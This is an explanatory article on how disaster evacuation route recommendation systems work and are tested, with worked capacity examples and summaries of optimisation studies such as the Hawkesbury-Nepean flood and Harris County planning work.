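# Evacuation route recommendation in disasters: how the systems work and how they are tested against real emergencies

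## What does an evacuation route recommendation system have to do?

An evacuation route recommendation system shows people, or the officials responsible for them, which way to leave when a fire, flood, storm or other hazard threatens. These systems include evacuation zone maps, phone apps with turn-by-turn directions, exit signs that change direction, and chatbots. Their recommendations are useful only if the roads or corridors can carry everyone who receives them.

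In August 2026, wildfires drove 65,000 people around Spokane, Washington, out of their homes within hours. Cars sat in gridlock on a single road, Indian Trail Road, and one couple decided to wait at home until the traffic cleared, according to KXLY's *Spokane area fires expose evacuation challenges as region grows* (2026). Later that month, officials ordered nearly 14,000 homes to evacuate because of a fire near Reno, Nevada. Scripps News' *Human-caused wildfire forces 42,000 to evacuate in Reno, officials say* (2026) puts the number of people at about 42,000.

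### The chain from ignition to safety

Before anyone can follow a route, somebody has to notice the hazard, judge how bad it is, decide to order people out and get the message to them. Then each household has to make up its mind, pack and go. Fire engineers add these delays together. Maranghides and Link (2025), in *WUI Fire Evacuation and Sheltering Considerations*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), use a formula that the fire-safety researcher Enrico Ronchi and others proposed:

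$$T_{\text{required}} = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{assess}} + t_{\text{intervene}} + t_{\text{notify}} + t_{\text{prepare}} + t_{\text{foot}} + t_{\text{vehicle}} + t_{\text{refuge}}$$

The second and third terms are the time the fire department takes to assess the fire and the time it takes to act. The last is the time a place of refuge takes to receive arriving evacuees. Route advice affects the two travel terms and does little for the others. The available time runs from ignition until the fire reaches the community or its roads out. If the sum of the terms exceeds it, some evacuees will be exposed to the fire, and better routes can only reduce their number.

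In the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people in and around Paradise, California, in November 2018, the early steps of the evacuation took up nearly all the available time. The first report of the fire came at about 06:25. Maranghides and Link found that eighty minutes later, officials were sending evacuation notices to zones just as the fire reached them, and that notices began to go out ahead of the fire only after 08:45. Paradise had planned to evacuate zone by zone, but embers started fires all over town, so officials ordered everyone out at once at 08:03. By 08:30, traffic had slowed badly throughout the town. Good route advice could have helped drivers choose among the five roads out, each of which fire closed at least once that day, but it could not have recovered the eighty minutes.

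A warning also has to reach people. Fires knock out phone towers, and Zehra and Wong (2023) note in *Systematic Review and Research Gaps on Wildfire Evacuations* that power cuts and overloaded networks can stop the rest from working. When warnings can't get through, a phone app that needs live data fails too.

The household then has to decide whether and when to leave. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) lists factors that delay evacuation or rule it out: children, elderly relatives and pets to look after, no car, no money, and nowhere to stay. Fear of the road is another factor. Lando, a fire battalion chief in Marin County, California, writes in *Wildfire survival improved by getting in car and leaving early* (2026) that many residents fear the traffic more than the flames, and that some say at public meetings that they will not evacuate at all. Route advice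 might therefore affect the decision to leave as well as the trip itself, since people who trust that there is a way out may leave sooner.

Planners usually draw departures over time as an S-shaped curve, because a few people leave immediately, most leave in a middle stretch, and stragglers follow. *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) traced such curves for the Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles, grouping neighbourhoods by when they were ordered to evacuate. To estimate traffic from such a curve, a planner multiplies the population by the share who decide to leave, then by the share of those who depart in a given interval. Intini, Ronchi and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic modeling for wildland-urban interface fire evacuation*, warn that this simple method can undercount trips when there is little notice, because parents drive to pick up their children before the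 family leaves together. A system that leaves out those trips will underestimate traffic on the roads it recommends.

### Whom the advice is for

Official plans are the oldest kind of system, and they advise emergency managers first. Planners divide an area into evacuation zones, estimate how long each will take to empty, and choose the roads that residents should use. Software now does some of this work. Computer simulations can locate the worst chokepoints in advance, and some fire departments use such systems during a fire, according to Michigan Public's *Many communities aren't ready for wildfire evacuations. Here's what they can do*. Residents receive an evacuation order for their zone, which may name a road to take.

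Navigation apps advise each driver separately. They usually compute the quickest route from the driver's current location, given current traffic, and update it along the way. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) puts Google Maps at over 2 billion monthly users.

Inside buildings, the system guides people on foot, for example with dynamic exit signs, whose arrows or messages can change to direct people away from a smoky stairwell. As with cars, too many people can be sent along the same route. *Cloud Enabled Emergency Navigation Using Faster-than-real-time Simulation* (2014) explains that a standard shortest-path method works well only when few people are present, because it tends to send everybody the same way. It proposes simulating the evacuation faster than it unfolds, identifying which people die in the simulation, and computing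 new routes for them.

Language-model assistants are the newest kind of evacuation route recommendation system. A resident types or speaks a question and gets an answer in ordinary sentences. An official might use the same software to draft instructions or sort through incoming reports. Whether the answer contains a sound route depends on the maps, road closures and hazard data the software can access.

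### Lanes and queues

A road's capacity is the greatest number of vehicles that can pass a point on it per hour. A route's bottleneck is the point with the least capacity relative to the traffic it must carry, and it limits the flow along the whole route. It may be a narrow bridge, a junction, or a stretch where two lanes merge into one. Clearance time is the time from the start of an evacuation until the last evacuee is out of the danger area. The *Freeway Management and Operations Handbook*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), includes time spent in queues in this total.

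Suppose 6,000 cars leave a town at an even rate over one hour, and the only way out is two lanes that each pass 900 cars an hour. A town of 4,000 households would produce that many cars if half the households took one car and half took two. Zehra and Wong report that between 49% and 62% of evacuees in three California wildfires took two or more vehicles. In the first hour 1,800 cars get through, leaving 4,200 in the queue. The lanes need another 2.3 hours to clear them, so the evacuation takes 3.3 hours, and the last driver to join the queue waits 2.3 hours. If each stopped car takes up about 7.5 metres, the queue reaches nearly 16 kilometres in each lane and probably backs up into the streets where people are still trying to leave their driveways.

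A third lane raises the flow to 2,700 cars an hour and cuts clearance to 2.2 hours. One way to add it is contraflow, which means temporarily running inbound lanes outbound. Route advice can add the same capacity by sending a third of the cars to a different road with room for 900 more cars an hour, but only if such a road exists. Dan Mahoney, a fire chief in Marin County, says in SEJ's *Faster, Fiercer Wildfires Are Testing Evacuation Plans* (2026) that in many areas "there's only one way in and out". The National Academies likewise conclude that some past evacuations had too much demand for the available capacity, a problem that management alone could not have solved without more roads or buses.

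Contraflow requires crews to clear the inbound lanes and barricade the ramps, and it may block the route fire engines need to get in. If the point where the reversed lanes rejoin the others is poorly designed, the bottleneck just moves down the road.

The figure of 900 cars is a guess, and the clearance time depends directly on it. It is more plausible for an ordinary two-lane road with junctions than for a motorway, where it would be low. When South Carolina evacuated its coast ahead of Hurricane Floyd in 1999, Interstate 26 carried at most 1,445 vehicles per lane per hour, and a drive that normally takes two and a half hours took between 14 and 18. On the way home, with contraflow in place, the peak was 2,082. FHWA credits contraflow for the 44% increase, but traffic was also going the other way, and message signs and radio advice directed drivers to alternate routes.

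If fire cuts the road two hours after the first car leaves, two lanes will have let 3,600 cars out and left 2,400 behind. Three lanes would have left 600 behind. An order given 80 minutes earlier would have got everybody out on the original two lanes, so in this example it helps more than an extra lane or the best possible choice of routes.

Another option is a phased evacuation, in which zones leave one after another. If the 6,000 cars left at an even rate over 3.3 hours, the last one would clear at about the same time as before, because the two lanes would be full either way, but hardly anyone would queue. People would wait at home instead, which is safer if the fire threatens the road but more dangerous if it threatens the houses.

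Phasing takes time, which a no-notice evacuation lacks. The term "no-notice" usually means that an evacuation starts with minutes or a few hours of warning, as in many wildfires. FHWA notes that such an evacuation can involve anything from one block of offices to an entire city.

### The fastest trip and the best evacuation

A navigation app that gives every driver the quickest route ordinarily works well, but it can cause trouble when many drivers follow it at once. Suppose 1,000 drivers can take either a long road, which always takes 30 minutes, or a short one, which takes 10 minutes when empty and one more minute for every 50 cars on it. Drivers will switch to the short road as long as it is quicker, until all 1,000 are on it and it also takes 30 minutes. No driver can then arrive sooner by changing route alone. Traffic theorists call this pattern the user equilibrium, and *A Simulation-Based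 Framework for Leveraging Shared Autonomous Vehicles to Enhance Disaster Evacuations* (2025) uses it as the rule for how drivers of private cars choose their routes.

If the drivers are instead split evenly, the short road takes 20 minutes and the long one still takes 30, so the average falls from 30 minutes to 25 and nobody is worse off. This is the system optimum, the pattern that is best for the evacuees as a whole. Drivers won't keep to it on their own, because each of the 500 on the long road could save almost ten minutes by switching. It depends on compliance, the share of people who follow the guidance. If 200 of those 500 ignore the advice, the short road takes 24 minutes and the average rises to 25.8.

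The system optimum also raises a moral problem, because in other road networks it leaves some drivers with a longer trip than they would have had at the user equilibrium. *User Equilibrium Route Assignment for Microscopic Pedestrian Simulation* (2014) asks whether evacuation signs may send a few people along worse paths for the benefit of many others. It partly sidesteps the question by arguing that the two patterns often differ little in realistic road networks, so planners can aim for the user equilibrium. That experience comes from everyday traffic, and it is less clear whether it carries over to a town that empties in an hour. Another option is to limit how much longer some people's trips can be. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) describes an evacuation method that keeps every evacuee's time within a set factor of the fastest evacuee's.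 In the example, a factor of 1.25 puts 700 cars on the short road and 300 on the long one, and the average trip is less than a minute longer than at the optimum.

Travel time is the wrong way to compare routes if one of them runs beside the fire. An app may send drivers down an empty street because it looks fast, with no record of why it is empty, and Los Angeles police warned drivers of this during the fires of December 2017. An evacuation has to get everyone out and keep the number exposed to the hazard small, and the plan with the shortest clearance time may not be the best at both. During the Camp Fire, first responders moved cars onto side roads within Paradise to get the end of the queue further from the flames, though this probably got nobody to safety sooner. Maranghides and Link also cite a traffic-modelling study in which contraflow and phased departures reduced the number of vehicles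 exposed to fire without necessarily shortening the evacuation. Software that scored plans by clearance time alone could have rejected both measures.

### Why developers cannot learn by trial

A commuter app gets feedback on the same road every working day, but an evacuation system may wait decades for a large evacuation in any one town. Evacuations are more frequent across whole regions. Canada had 566 wildfire evacuations between 2008 and 2018, and at least 11 California fires between 2017 and 2019 each forced more than 10,000 people to leave. Maranghides and Link use these figures to argue, fairly, that wildfires cause evacuations more often than hurricanes do. But they caution that findings from one community transfer poorly to another with different roads, residents and fire behaviour. A failed trial may also kill people. Much of the existing knowledge comes from hurricanes, which give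 days of warning. FHWA judges that agencies tend to monitor no-notice evacuations without managing them well.

So developers mostly have to test their advice on models of evacuations, and a model needs two checks. Verification checks whether the model computes what its designers meant it to compute. For the town above, that means entering 6,000 cars and two lanes that each carry 900 cars an hour, and seeing whether the result is 3.3 hours. Validation checks whether the output matches what happens in the world. For the town, that would take counts of how many cars an hour the two lanes carry when drivers are frightened and the air is full of smoke. A program can pass verification and still be wrong by hours. Maranghides and Link hold that both checks must be repeated whenever a model is put to a new use, such as applying a forest-fire model to a burning town.

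## How do optimisation methods compute evacuation routes?

Optimisation methods treat an evacuation as a flow of cars through a road network. They search for the routes and departure times that score best on a measure such as the number of people out by a deadline, the average time people take, or clearance time. Planners can run them months ahead to draw up zone plans, or during an emergency if the software is fast enough.

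An ordinary road map shows which roads connect and how much traffic each can carry, but not how conditions change over time. A bridge that is clear at noon may be full at one o'clock and flooded by two.

### Adding time to the map

The usual remedy is a time-expanded network, a copy of the road map for each time step, so that moving and waiting both become links in one graph. Hasan and Van Hentenryck (2020), in *Large-Scale Zone-Based Evacuation Planning*, credit the idea to the mathematicians Ford and Fulkerson. The software builds the network in five steps:

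1. Divide the planning period into equal time steps, for example of five minutes.
2. Copy every home zone, junction and safe place once for each step.
3. For a road that takes two steps to drive, link its start at each step to its end two steps later. Give each link the number of cars that the road admits in one step.
4. Link each home zone to its own next copy, so that cars can wait there, and do the same for the safe places.
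5. Delete every link on which a car would still be on the road when the hazard cuts it.

Suppose 100 cars must leave a town by either road A, which takes 2 time steps, or road B, which takes 4, and each road admits 10 cars per step. A network that covers 7 steps has six links for road A, because cars that leave at steps 0 to 5 arrive by step 7. It has four links for road B, for departures at steps 0 to 3. Each link holds 10 cars, so the ten links can carry all 100, with 60 on road A and 40 on road B, and the last cars arrive at step 7. A 6-step network has only eight road links and room for 80 cars, so no plan can finish sooner. If every car took road A, the last ten would leave at step 9 and arrive at step 11.

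If fire cuts road A at step 4, cars that left at steps 0, 1 and 2 get through, but the 30 due to leave by A after that are stranded. *A Constraint Programming Approach for Non-Preemptive Evacuation Scheduling* (Even, Schutt and Van Hentenryck, 2015) calculates a last safe departure time for each route. For each road on the route, it subtracts the travel time to the end of that road from the time the hazard cuts it, then takes the earliest result. For road A, this is step 2. If planners know in advance when the fire will cut the road, they can send 30 cars by A and 70 by B, and everyone is out by step 10.

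| Plan | Last arrival if A stays open | Result if fire cuts A at step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 cars by A | Step 11 | 70 cars stranded |
| 60 by A, 40 by B | Step 7 | 30 cars stranded |
| 30 by A, 70 by B | Step 10 | Everyone out by step 10 |

### Maximum flow and quickest flow

*Intelligent Evacuation Route Planning Algorithm Based on Maximum Flow* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes two standard problems that planners can solve on such a network. The maximum dynamic flow problem is to find the largest number of people who can reach safety within a fixed time. The quickest flow problem is to find the shortest time in which a fixed number of people can reach safety.

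For the maximum flow, the unknowns are the numbers of cars that enter each road at each step. Write $\varphi_{ij}^{t}$ for the number that enter the road from $i$ to $j$ at step $t$, $s_{ij}$ for its travel time, $u_{ij}$ for its capacity per step, $d_k$ for the number of cars in zone $k$, and $T$ for the deadline. The software then solves

$$\max \sum_{j \text{ safe}}\ \sum_{i}\ \sum_{t \le T - s_{ij}} \varphi_{ij}^{t}$$

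subject to

$$0 \le \varphi_{ij}^{t} \le u_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i} \varphi_{ij}^{\,t-s_{ij}} = \sum_{m} \varphi_{jm}^{t}, \qquad \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \varphi_{kj}^{t} \le d_k .$$

The objective is the number of cars that reach safe places by the deadline. The capacity constraint keeps each road within its limit at every time step. The conservation constraint requires as many cars to leave each junction as arrive there in the same time step. The last constraint prevents a zone from sending out more cars than it has.

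The best-known way to solve a maximum-flow problem is the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm. It repeatedly finds a path through the network with spare capacity and fills it, cancelling part of an earlier assignment if that frees up room. When no such path remains, the flow is provably the largest possible.

Liu and colleagues find the quickest flow by repeating that calculation with different deadlines. In the 100-car example, a search might start with 16 steps as a safe upper limit and try eight first. Eight steps give room for 120 cars, so the next trial is four, which gives room for only 40. Six steps give room for 80 and seven for exactly 100, so the quickest evacuation takes seven steps. Each trial halves the remaining range, so even a very long planning period takes few trials.

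The choice of objective affects who waits. Splitting the cars 60 to 40 lowers both the clearance time and the average arrival time, which falls from 6.5 steps to 4.9. On larger networks, however, a plan can improve the average by leaving a few people until last. Islam, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Assisted Optimization for Large-Scale Evacuation Planning with Congestion-Dependent Delays*, also tried an average that leaves out these "outliers", so their long waits don't count against the plan.

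### One route for each zone

A pure maximum-flow plan may send two neighbours down different roads at different times, and no emergency service could communicate such a plan to a whole town. Hasan and Van Hentenryck therefore study zone-based plans, which give everyone in a residential zone the same route, as most emergency services already do.

The restriction makes the problem much harder to solve, because each road is now either on a zone's route or off it, and the software has to search among combinations of roads. Islam and colleagues prove that, for their version of the problem, even finding a plan within a logarithmic factor of the best one is NP-hard, so no known efficient method can do it for every network. Representing time also makes the networks much larger. Their map of Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, has 1,338 nodes and 1,751 road links, but covering 15 hours in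 two-minute steps expands it to about 685,000 nodes and 842,000 links. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, found no workable plan for the expanded network within an hour.

Planners often add three further features:

- **Convergent routes.** All cars that reach a junction leave it by the same road, so the routes form trees that lead to the safe places. Drivers meet no forks at which to hesitate or change their minds, and police can close the roads that the plan leaves unused. The cost is that fewer roads carry traffic.
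- **Contraflow.** The software decides for each road whether to lend one direction's lanes to the other. In a convergent plan this is easy, because no road carries evacuees both ways. The software adds the two capacities together and reverses only the roads whose planned traffic exceeds their normal capacity. This assumes that a reversed lane carries as many cars as an ordinary one.
- **Uninterrupted departures.** Once a zone starts to leave, it keeps leaving until it is empty. Without this rule, the software fills gaps in the traffic by releasing a zone's cars in bursts. In one example from Hasan and Van Hentenryck, the uninterrupted schedule for a zone of 569 evacuees starts at minute 85 and sends out 25 every five minutes.

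### Benders decomposition and column generation

Even with one route per zone, the full problem is too big to solve all at once, so most methods choose routes and schedule departures separately.

Benders decomposition alternates between choosing routes and scheduling departures. One program, called the master problem, picks a route for each zone on the ordinary map. It checks only that no road carries more cars over the whole period than its total capacity and ignores when they get there, so its result is an upper limit on the number of people who can get out. A second program schedules departures along those routes on the time-expanded network, which gives a number that is achievable in the model. It also calculates, for each road and time step, how many more people would get out if the road admitted one more car at that moment. The software uses these values to add a constraint to the master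 problem, which lowers the upper limit for any set of routes that depends on the same bottlenecks. The two programs take turns until the upper limit equals the achievable number.

At that point the planner knows that no better plan of this kind exists. With three times the region's population and no contraflow, the convergent version took 138 rounds and 16 minutes to prove that 68.5% was the largest share of vehicles that could get out in ten hours. After 24 hours, the version that allowed forks was still within 0.2% of a proof but had not reached one. It is slower because it has to track each zone's cars separately, whereas convergent routes let the software treat all the cars on a road as one flow.

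Column generation builds up a set of plans, each giving one zone a route, a start time and a steady departure rate. There are far too many possible plans to list, so the software begins with a few and finds the best combination that fits the road capacities. It then assigns a penalty to each road at each time step, much as in the Benders method, and searches for a new plan for each zone that avoids the roads and times with high penalties. This search is a shortest-path problem on the time-expanded network. The software adds any plan that would improve the total and stops when it finds none.

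This method gives each plan a steady departure rate, so departures are uninterrupted by design. However, about 44% of the routes it generated passed through the same junction twice at different times, which the time-expanded network allows but which would make residents doubt the plan. Hasan and Van Hentenryck ruled out such loops without making the plans worse, though the computation usually took longer.

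### The Hawkesbury-Nepean flood study

Hasan and Van Hentenryck tested these methods on the Hawkesbury-Nepean region north-west of Sydney, a flood plain below the Warragamba Dam. A major spill would force about 80,000 people to leave, according to Even and colleagues. The map has 80 evacuation nodes (residential zones), 184 transit nodes (junctions) and 5 safe nodes, with 38,343 vehicles to move. They used a simulation of a 1-in-100-year flood to determine when water would block each road.

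The authors then ran every plan through SUMO, an open-source microscopic traffic simulator, which models each vehicle individually. SUMO calculates how closely each car follows the one ahead and when it changes lane, so it can simulate jams that the planning model leaves out. The table gives clearance times in minutes for the region's actual population.

| Kind of plan | Computing time, no contraflow | Planned clearance | Simulated clearance | Planned, with contraflow | Simulated, with contraflow |
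|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forks allowed (Benders) | 814 | 260 | 343 | 195 | 274 |
| Forks allowed (faster heuristic) | 29 | 280 | 373 | 200 | 227 |
| Convergent routes (Benders) | 11 | 335 | 399 | 225 | 249 |
| Uninterrupted departures (column generation) | 1,593 | 455 | 428 | 235 | 252 |

The Benders plan with forks has the shortest planned clearance time but the longest simulated time with contraflow, because streams of cars that cross and separate at junctions delay each other. Averaged over all population sizes, its simulated clearance with contraflow took 49% longer than planned, compared with 20% for convergent routes and 6% for uninterrupted departures. Column generation leaves some road capacity unused, so its plans are slower but less prone to jams. Without contraflow, its simulated times were slightly shorter than planned, because the model rounds every road's travel time up to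 a multiple of five minutes.

The differences grew with the population. With three times as many vehicles, a ten-hour deadline and contraflow, the Benders plan with forks was calculated to evacuate every vehicle but evacuated only 70.2% in simulation. The convergent plan evacuated 92.3%, about 25,000 more vehicles. Without contraflow, however, the convergent plan did worst, with 61.4% against 70.4% for the Benders plan with forks. The advantage of convergent routes therefore seems to depend on the extra lanes, which did not improve the simulated results of the Benders plan with forks here.

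Some of the methods are fast enough to use while a flood is rising. With a ten-hour deadline and the actual population, the heuristic took about three seconds and the convergent method about half a minute, but column generation took more than a day. Even and colleagues offer a quicker way to schedule uninterrupted departures. Their program takes the routes as given and uses logical deduction to narrow down each zone's possible start times and departure rates. Within a few seconds, it produced schedules for the same region that were at most 6% worse than the best schedules with interruptions. They also tried letting only one zone use a road at a time, but this was so much slower that they advise against it when there is little warning.

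The SUMO runs test how well the planning model handles traffic, but like the model, they assume that every driver leaves at the assigned minute and takes the assigned route, and that the water arrives at the predicted time.

### Perfect obedience and fixed travel times

The standard objection to optimised plans is that they assume evacuees obey perfectly and road capacities stay fixed. Some modellers state such assumptions openly. In *Comprehensive Optimization of Emergency Evacuation Route and Departure Time under Traffic Control*, Li, Zhou and Liu (2014) optimised routes and departure times for parts of Beijing. They assume that planners know the number of vehicles, that the roads are empty when the evacuation starts, and that traffic control keeps evacuees apart from rescue vehicles.

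Many models also give each road a constant travel time, however crowded it is. Islam and colleagues measured the effect of this assumption in Harris County, using one car for each of about 1.5 million households. The plan they computed with the convergent Benders method had a predicted evacuation time of 7.8 hours, but it took 30.3 hours in a traffic simulator in which cars slow down as roads fill up. Their own search method produced a plan with a predicted time of 5.8 hours, which took 24.3 hours in the simulator.

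The software then simulates the first 10% of departures from each location, records the average travel time on each road, updates the network with these times and solves the optimisation again. It does this ten times. The final plan was predicted to take 19.0 hours and took 20.1 in the simulator, an error of about 6%. It got people out sooner by keeping many of them at home longer, which kept traffic moving. The computation took about seven and a half hours, which is acceptable before a hurricane but too slow for most wildfires.

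The convergent method had looked much more reliable in the Hawkesbury-Nepean study, where simulated clearance took only about a fifth longer than planned. Harris County had far more cars, and the two teams used different simulators, so it is hard to say which explains the difference. A close match between planned and simulated clearance times on one road network is weak evidence that the same method will match as well on another.

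Liu and colleagues account for crowding without a simulator. They calculate how many people can get through each path by a given deadline if travel slows as the path fills, and use that number as the path's capacity. This works only if traffic on one path never affects another. That may be true of the housing estate in their example, which has 16 buildings and three gates, but not of a town whose routes merge.

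Fear and smoke probably reduce road capacity less than crowding does. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (Lu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites traffic measurements from California's 2019 Kincade Fire and 2020 Glass Fire. Drivers went about 3.5 kilometres per hour slower than usual at any given traffic density, and the maximum flow fell by 2% to 5%. A planner can allow for this by reducing road capacities slightly.

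Disobedience is harder to correct for. If 20 of the 40 cars sent by road B in the example take road A instead, the last car arrives at step 9 rather than step 7. Convergent plans deal with this partly by closing the other roads. *A Scalable Game-theoretic Approach to Urban Evacuation Routing and Scheduling* (2024) treats the choice of route and departure time as a game and looks for an equilibrium plan, much like the user equilibrium in ordinary traffic. In tests on Virginia Beach and Harris County, the total evacuation time was close to the best possible, and the method handled larger problems than time-expanded networks could. Such a plan gives people less reason to disobey, provided they know how long each route would take them.

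### Plans for an uncertain emergency

In the 100-car example, planners may not know whether fire will cut road A. They could send 30 cars by A and 70 by B, which takes ten steps whether or not A is cut. This robust plan minimises the worst outcome, but if A stays open it takes three steps longer than the fastest plan. A stochastic plan weighs the outcomes by their probability. If the chance of a cut were 1%, the fastest plan would strand 0.3 cars on average, and a planner who looked only at averages might accept that. Estimating the probability is difficult because large disasters are rare.

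The planners could also start with the faster plan and compute a new one when conditions change. If they learn at step 3 that A will close, they can send the remaining 40 cars by B and have everyone out by step 10, as if they had known from the start. If they learn only when the road closes at step 4, the ten cars that left by A at step 3 are trapped, but the other 20 bound for A can still escape by B. Recomputing works only if the new instructions reach drivers in time, and in a wildfire the plan may have to change each time the fire forecast does.

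*Evacuation Planning for Disaster Preparedness* (Kim, Bodur and colleagues, 2026) applies the robust approach to an unknown number of evacuees. Before the disaster, its model chooses which shelters to open, what share of each neighbourhood takes each route, and where to park trailers of relief supplies. It minimises the worst-case sum of travel time, which rises with traffic, and unmet need for supplies. It also limits detours. If a shelter is open, the model sends nobody on a route longer than the longest route from their neighbourhood to that shelter. After the disaster, only the supplies can be redirected, because residents have to know their routes beforehand.

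On the road network of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, central routing cut the worst-case evacuation time by up to 79.3% compared with letting evacuees choose among the acceptable routes themselves. This was the largest gain in the experiments. A real evacuation would probably gain less, because the comparison assumes full obedience in one case and no coordination in the other.

*A Relaxation-Based Decomposition Approach for Solving a Supported-Evacuation Problem in Wildfires* (2026) uses stochastic optimisation to plan the evacuation of people who cannot leave by themselves and wait at assembly points inside the fire zone. Planners do not yet know which roads will be open or how many patients there will be. Several types of vehicle with different capacities must collect the patients within strict time limits.

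*Optimal Evacuation Control in Large Urban Networks With Stochastic Demand* (Hammerl, 2025) presents a method that controls when people leave, without computing detailed routes. It uses model predictive control, in which software computes a plan, carries out only the first part, and then computes again from the new situation. To keep each computation small, the model treats the city's streets as a single pool of traffic and tracks how far the cars in it still have to go. Officials slow the inflow with staged departure orders or signals on motorway ramps. The software scores each plan on both delay and exposure to the hazard, so holding people in a place that is about to flood counts against the plan. Hammerl demonstrates the method on a simulated flood of Amager, a low-lying island in Copenhagen.

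Accidents are a harder kind of uncertainty because they become more likely on the roads where a plan sends the most cars. Hasan and Van Hentenryck suggest borrowing a rule from electricity grids, where operators make sure the system keeps working if any single line fails. An evacuation plan would then have a fallback for the loss of each road, chosen to disturb the other evacuees as little as possible. In 2020 they wrote that large zone-based planning under uncertainty was mostly unexplored.

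### When the exits are full

Better routes help only while some road out of the area has spare capacity. *Equivalent Circuit Model based Electric Vehicle Evacuation with Mobile Charging Stations* (2026) optimised the evacuation of electric cars on the road network of Anaheim, California, with 20 mobile charging stations. Minimising the average evacuation time lowered it, but the longest evacuation time hardly changed whichever objective the software used. The study attributes this to the physical limits of the roads.

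Lu and colleagues found the same in a model of Lahaina, Hawaii, where a fire killed 102 people in August 2023. They removed roads from the model at the times when power lines, debris and fire had actually closed them, and let the software adjust how traffic divided at each junction. For the period from 11:00 to 15:25, with light traffic, 3,781 cars got out without the adjustments and about 14 more got out with them. With heavier traffic, 8,834 cars got out with or without the adjustments, because the exits were already full.

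Reversing one southbound lane at the town's northern exit did far more, letting 685 more vehicles out between 15:25 and 16:47 in the congested case. The roads leading to that exit could deliver at most 2,500 cars an hour, and each exit lane carried 1,000, so the exit needed three lanes. Reversing the other southbound lane as well added nothing, so Lu and colleagues recommend keeping it for emergency vehicles. The southbound roads out of town opened at about 16:47, and the software then routed many of the remaining cars that way. They conclude that a plan should secure exits in several directions before it optimises any single route.

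## What do weather data and the type of disaster change?

An optimiser needs three inputs about the hazard to choose a route: which roads the hazard will cut and when, how long people have, and where they will be safe. Weather data and hazard forecasts, such as the flood simulation in the Hawkesbury-Nepean study, improve route recommendations mainly by improving these inputs. The type of disaster determines how early and accurately anyone can know them.

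### Six hazards compared

The hazards differ most in how much warning they give. Matias and Brandt (2026), in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, report that Google's models forecast cyclones up to 15 days ahead, river floods up to seven days ahead and flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead. For earthquakes, Android phones detect the first, weaker waves and send an alert seconds before the destructive ones arrive. These are the company's own figures for the longest range of each forecast, and they don't measure how often forecasts at that range are right. At 15 days, the cyclone forecast is a set of up to 1,000 possible storms, and no official could use it to decide which streets to empty.

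| Hazard | Usual warning | What closes a route | Who travels, and how | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Days | Storm surge, flooding, wind on high bridges, fallen trees | Whole counties, mostly by car, often a long way inland | Storm track, intensity, landfall time, surge depth |
| River flood | Hours to days | Water over low roads and bridges | Residents of the flood plain, mostly by car, to higher ground | Rainfall, river gauges, forecast depth |
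| Flash flood | Minutes to hours | Water in underpasses and dips | Drivers already on the road, and people on low floors who need to go up | Radar rainfall, local reports |
| Wildfire | Minutes to hours | Flames, smoke, power lines, abandoned cars | Whole neighbourhoods, mostly by car | Wind, dryness of vegetation, slope, fire perimeter |
| Earthquake and local tsunami | Seconds for the shaking, minutes for the wave | Collapsed bridges, debris, then water | Mostly people on foot, uphill or to the upper floors of a strong building | Seismometers, sea-level gauges, flood-zone maps |
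| Building fire | Minutes | Smoke and heat in corridors and stairwells | Occupants on foot, some of whom cannot use stairs | Smoke and heat detectors, cameras |

Evacuation traffic is easiest to forecast for hurricanes. *Deploying scalable traffic prediction models for efficient management* (2024) attributes this to a storm's intensity and landfall location, which influence when people leave, where they go and which road they take. The study also notes that powerful hurricanes are rare in any one region and that storm damage can knock out road sensors. After a strong coastal earthquake, there may be no time for a forecast, and the shaking itself is the signal to head for high ground.

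The fourth column of the table needs information that no weather service has. In an interview for *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), Jason Fallon, who heads wildland fire intelligence at the US Wildland Fire Service, gives the example of a model that does not know that the residents at the end of a road have no vehicles. Even with a perfect fire forecast, it could send them a driving route.

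### What a "disaster type" label can do

Suppose a route recommender has a menu for the type of disaster. In the town of 100 cars, the fastest plan sends 60 cars by road A and 40 by road B and gets everyone out by step 7. If the plan stays the same whether the user picks "wildfire" or "flood", the menu does nothing. The type can change the plan in three ways:

- **Road closures.** If fire will cut road A at step 4, the best plan sends 30 cars by A and 70 by B.
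- **The deadline.** If everyone must be out by step 6, only 80 cars can make it, and the other 20 households need a refuge in town.
- **The destination.** If road A leads to a shelter on the flood plain, all 100 cars must take road B, and the last arrives at step 13.

These changes require a fire map, a depth forecast or a list of shelters, so a label such as "wildfire" or "flood" is useful only for selecting the right data and model. A trained system could learn something from the label alone if its training data included many evacuations of each type, but it would learn what floods do on average, and the best route depends on which roads the current flood will cover.

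Most published systems handle one hazard and have no such menu. The nearest equivalent is in the hurricane traffic model from *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Dynamic Multi-Graph Fusion for Evacuation Traffic Prediction* (Rafi and Hasan, 2026), which used data from 12 storms that hit Florida between 2016 and 2024. Its inputs include yes-or-no labels for the evacuation day and the day of landfall, the hours left before landfall, the distance from the landfall point and the number of people under evacuation orders. During training, a second program hid one input at a time and learned which ones the model needed least. It seldom hid past traffic volume, the weekday, the hours before landfall or the number of people under orders. The last two were therefore the most useful storm information, and the type of disaster alone would not provide either.

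*WiSE 2.0* (Chalgham, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a wildfire planning tool that can run with or without a fire model. With a fire model, the tool works out when the fire will reach each section of road. Without one, the user enters a minimum, a mean and a maximum time until conditions become unsurvivable. These times set a deadline but don't help choose between roads.

### Trigger points

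A trigger point is a place such that, once the hazard reaches it, a community must start to leave. Its distance $d$ from the community is the speed of the hazard, $v$, multiplied by the time people need, $T$:

$$d = v \times T$$

If it takes 4 hours to warn people and clear the area, and a fire advances 2 km an hour, the evacuation must start by the time the fire is 8 km away. If the wind doubles the fire's speed, that distance becomes 16 km.

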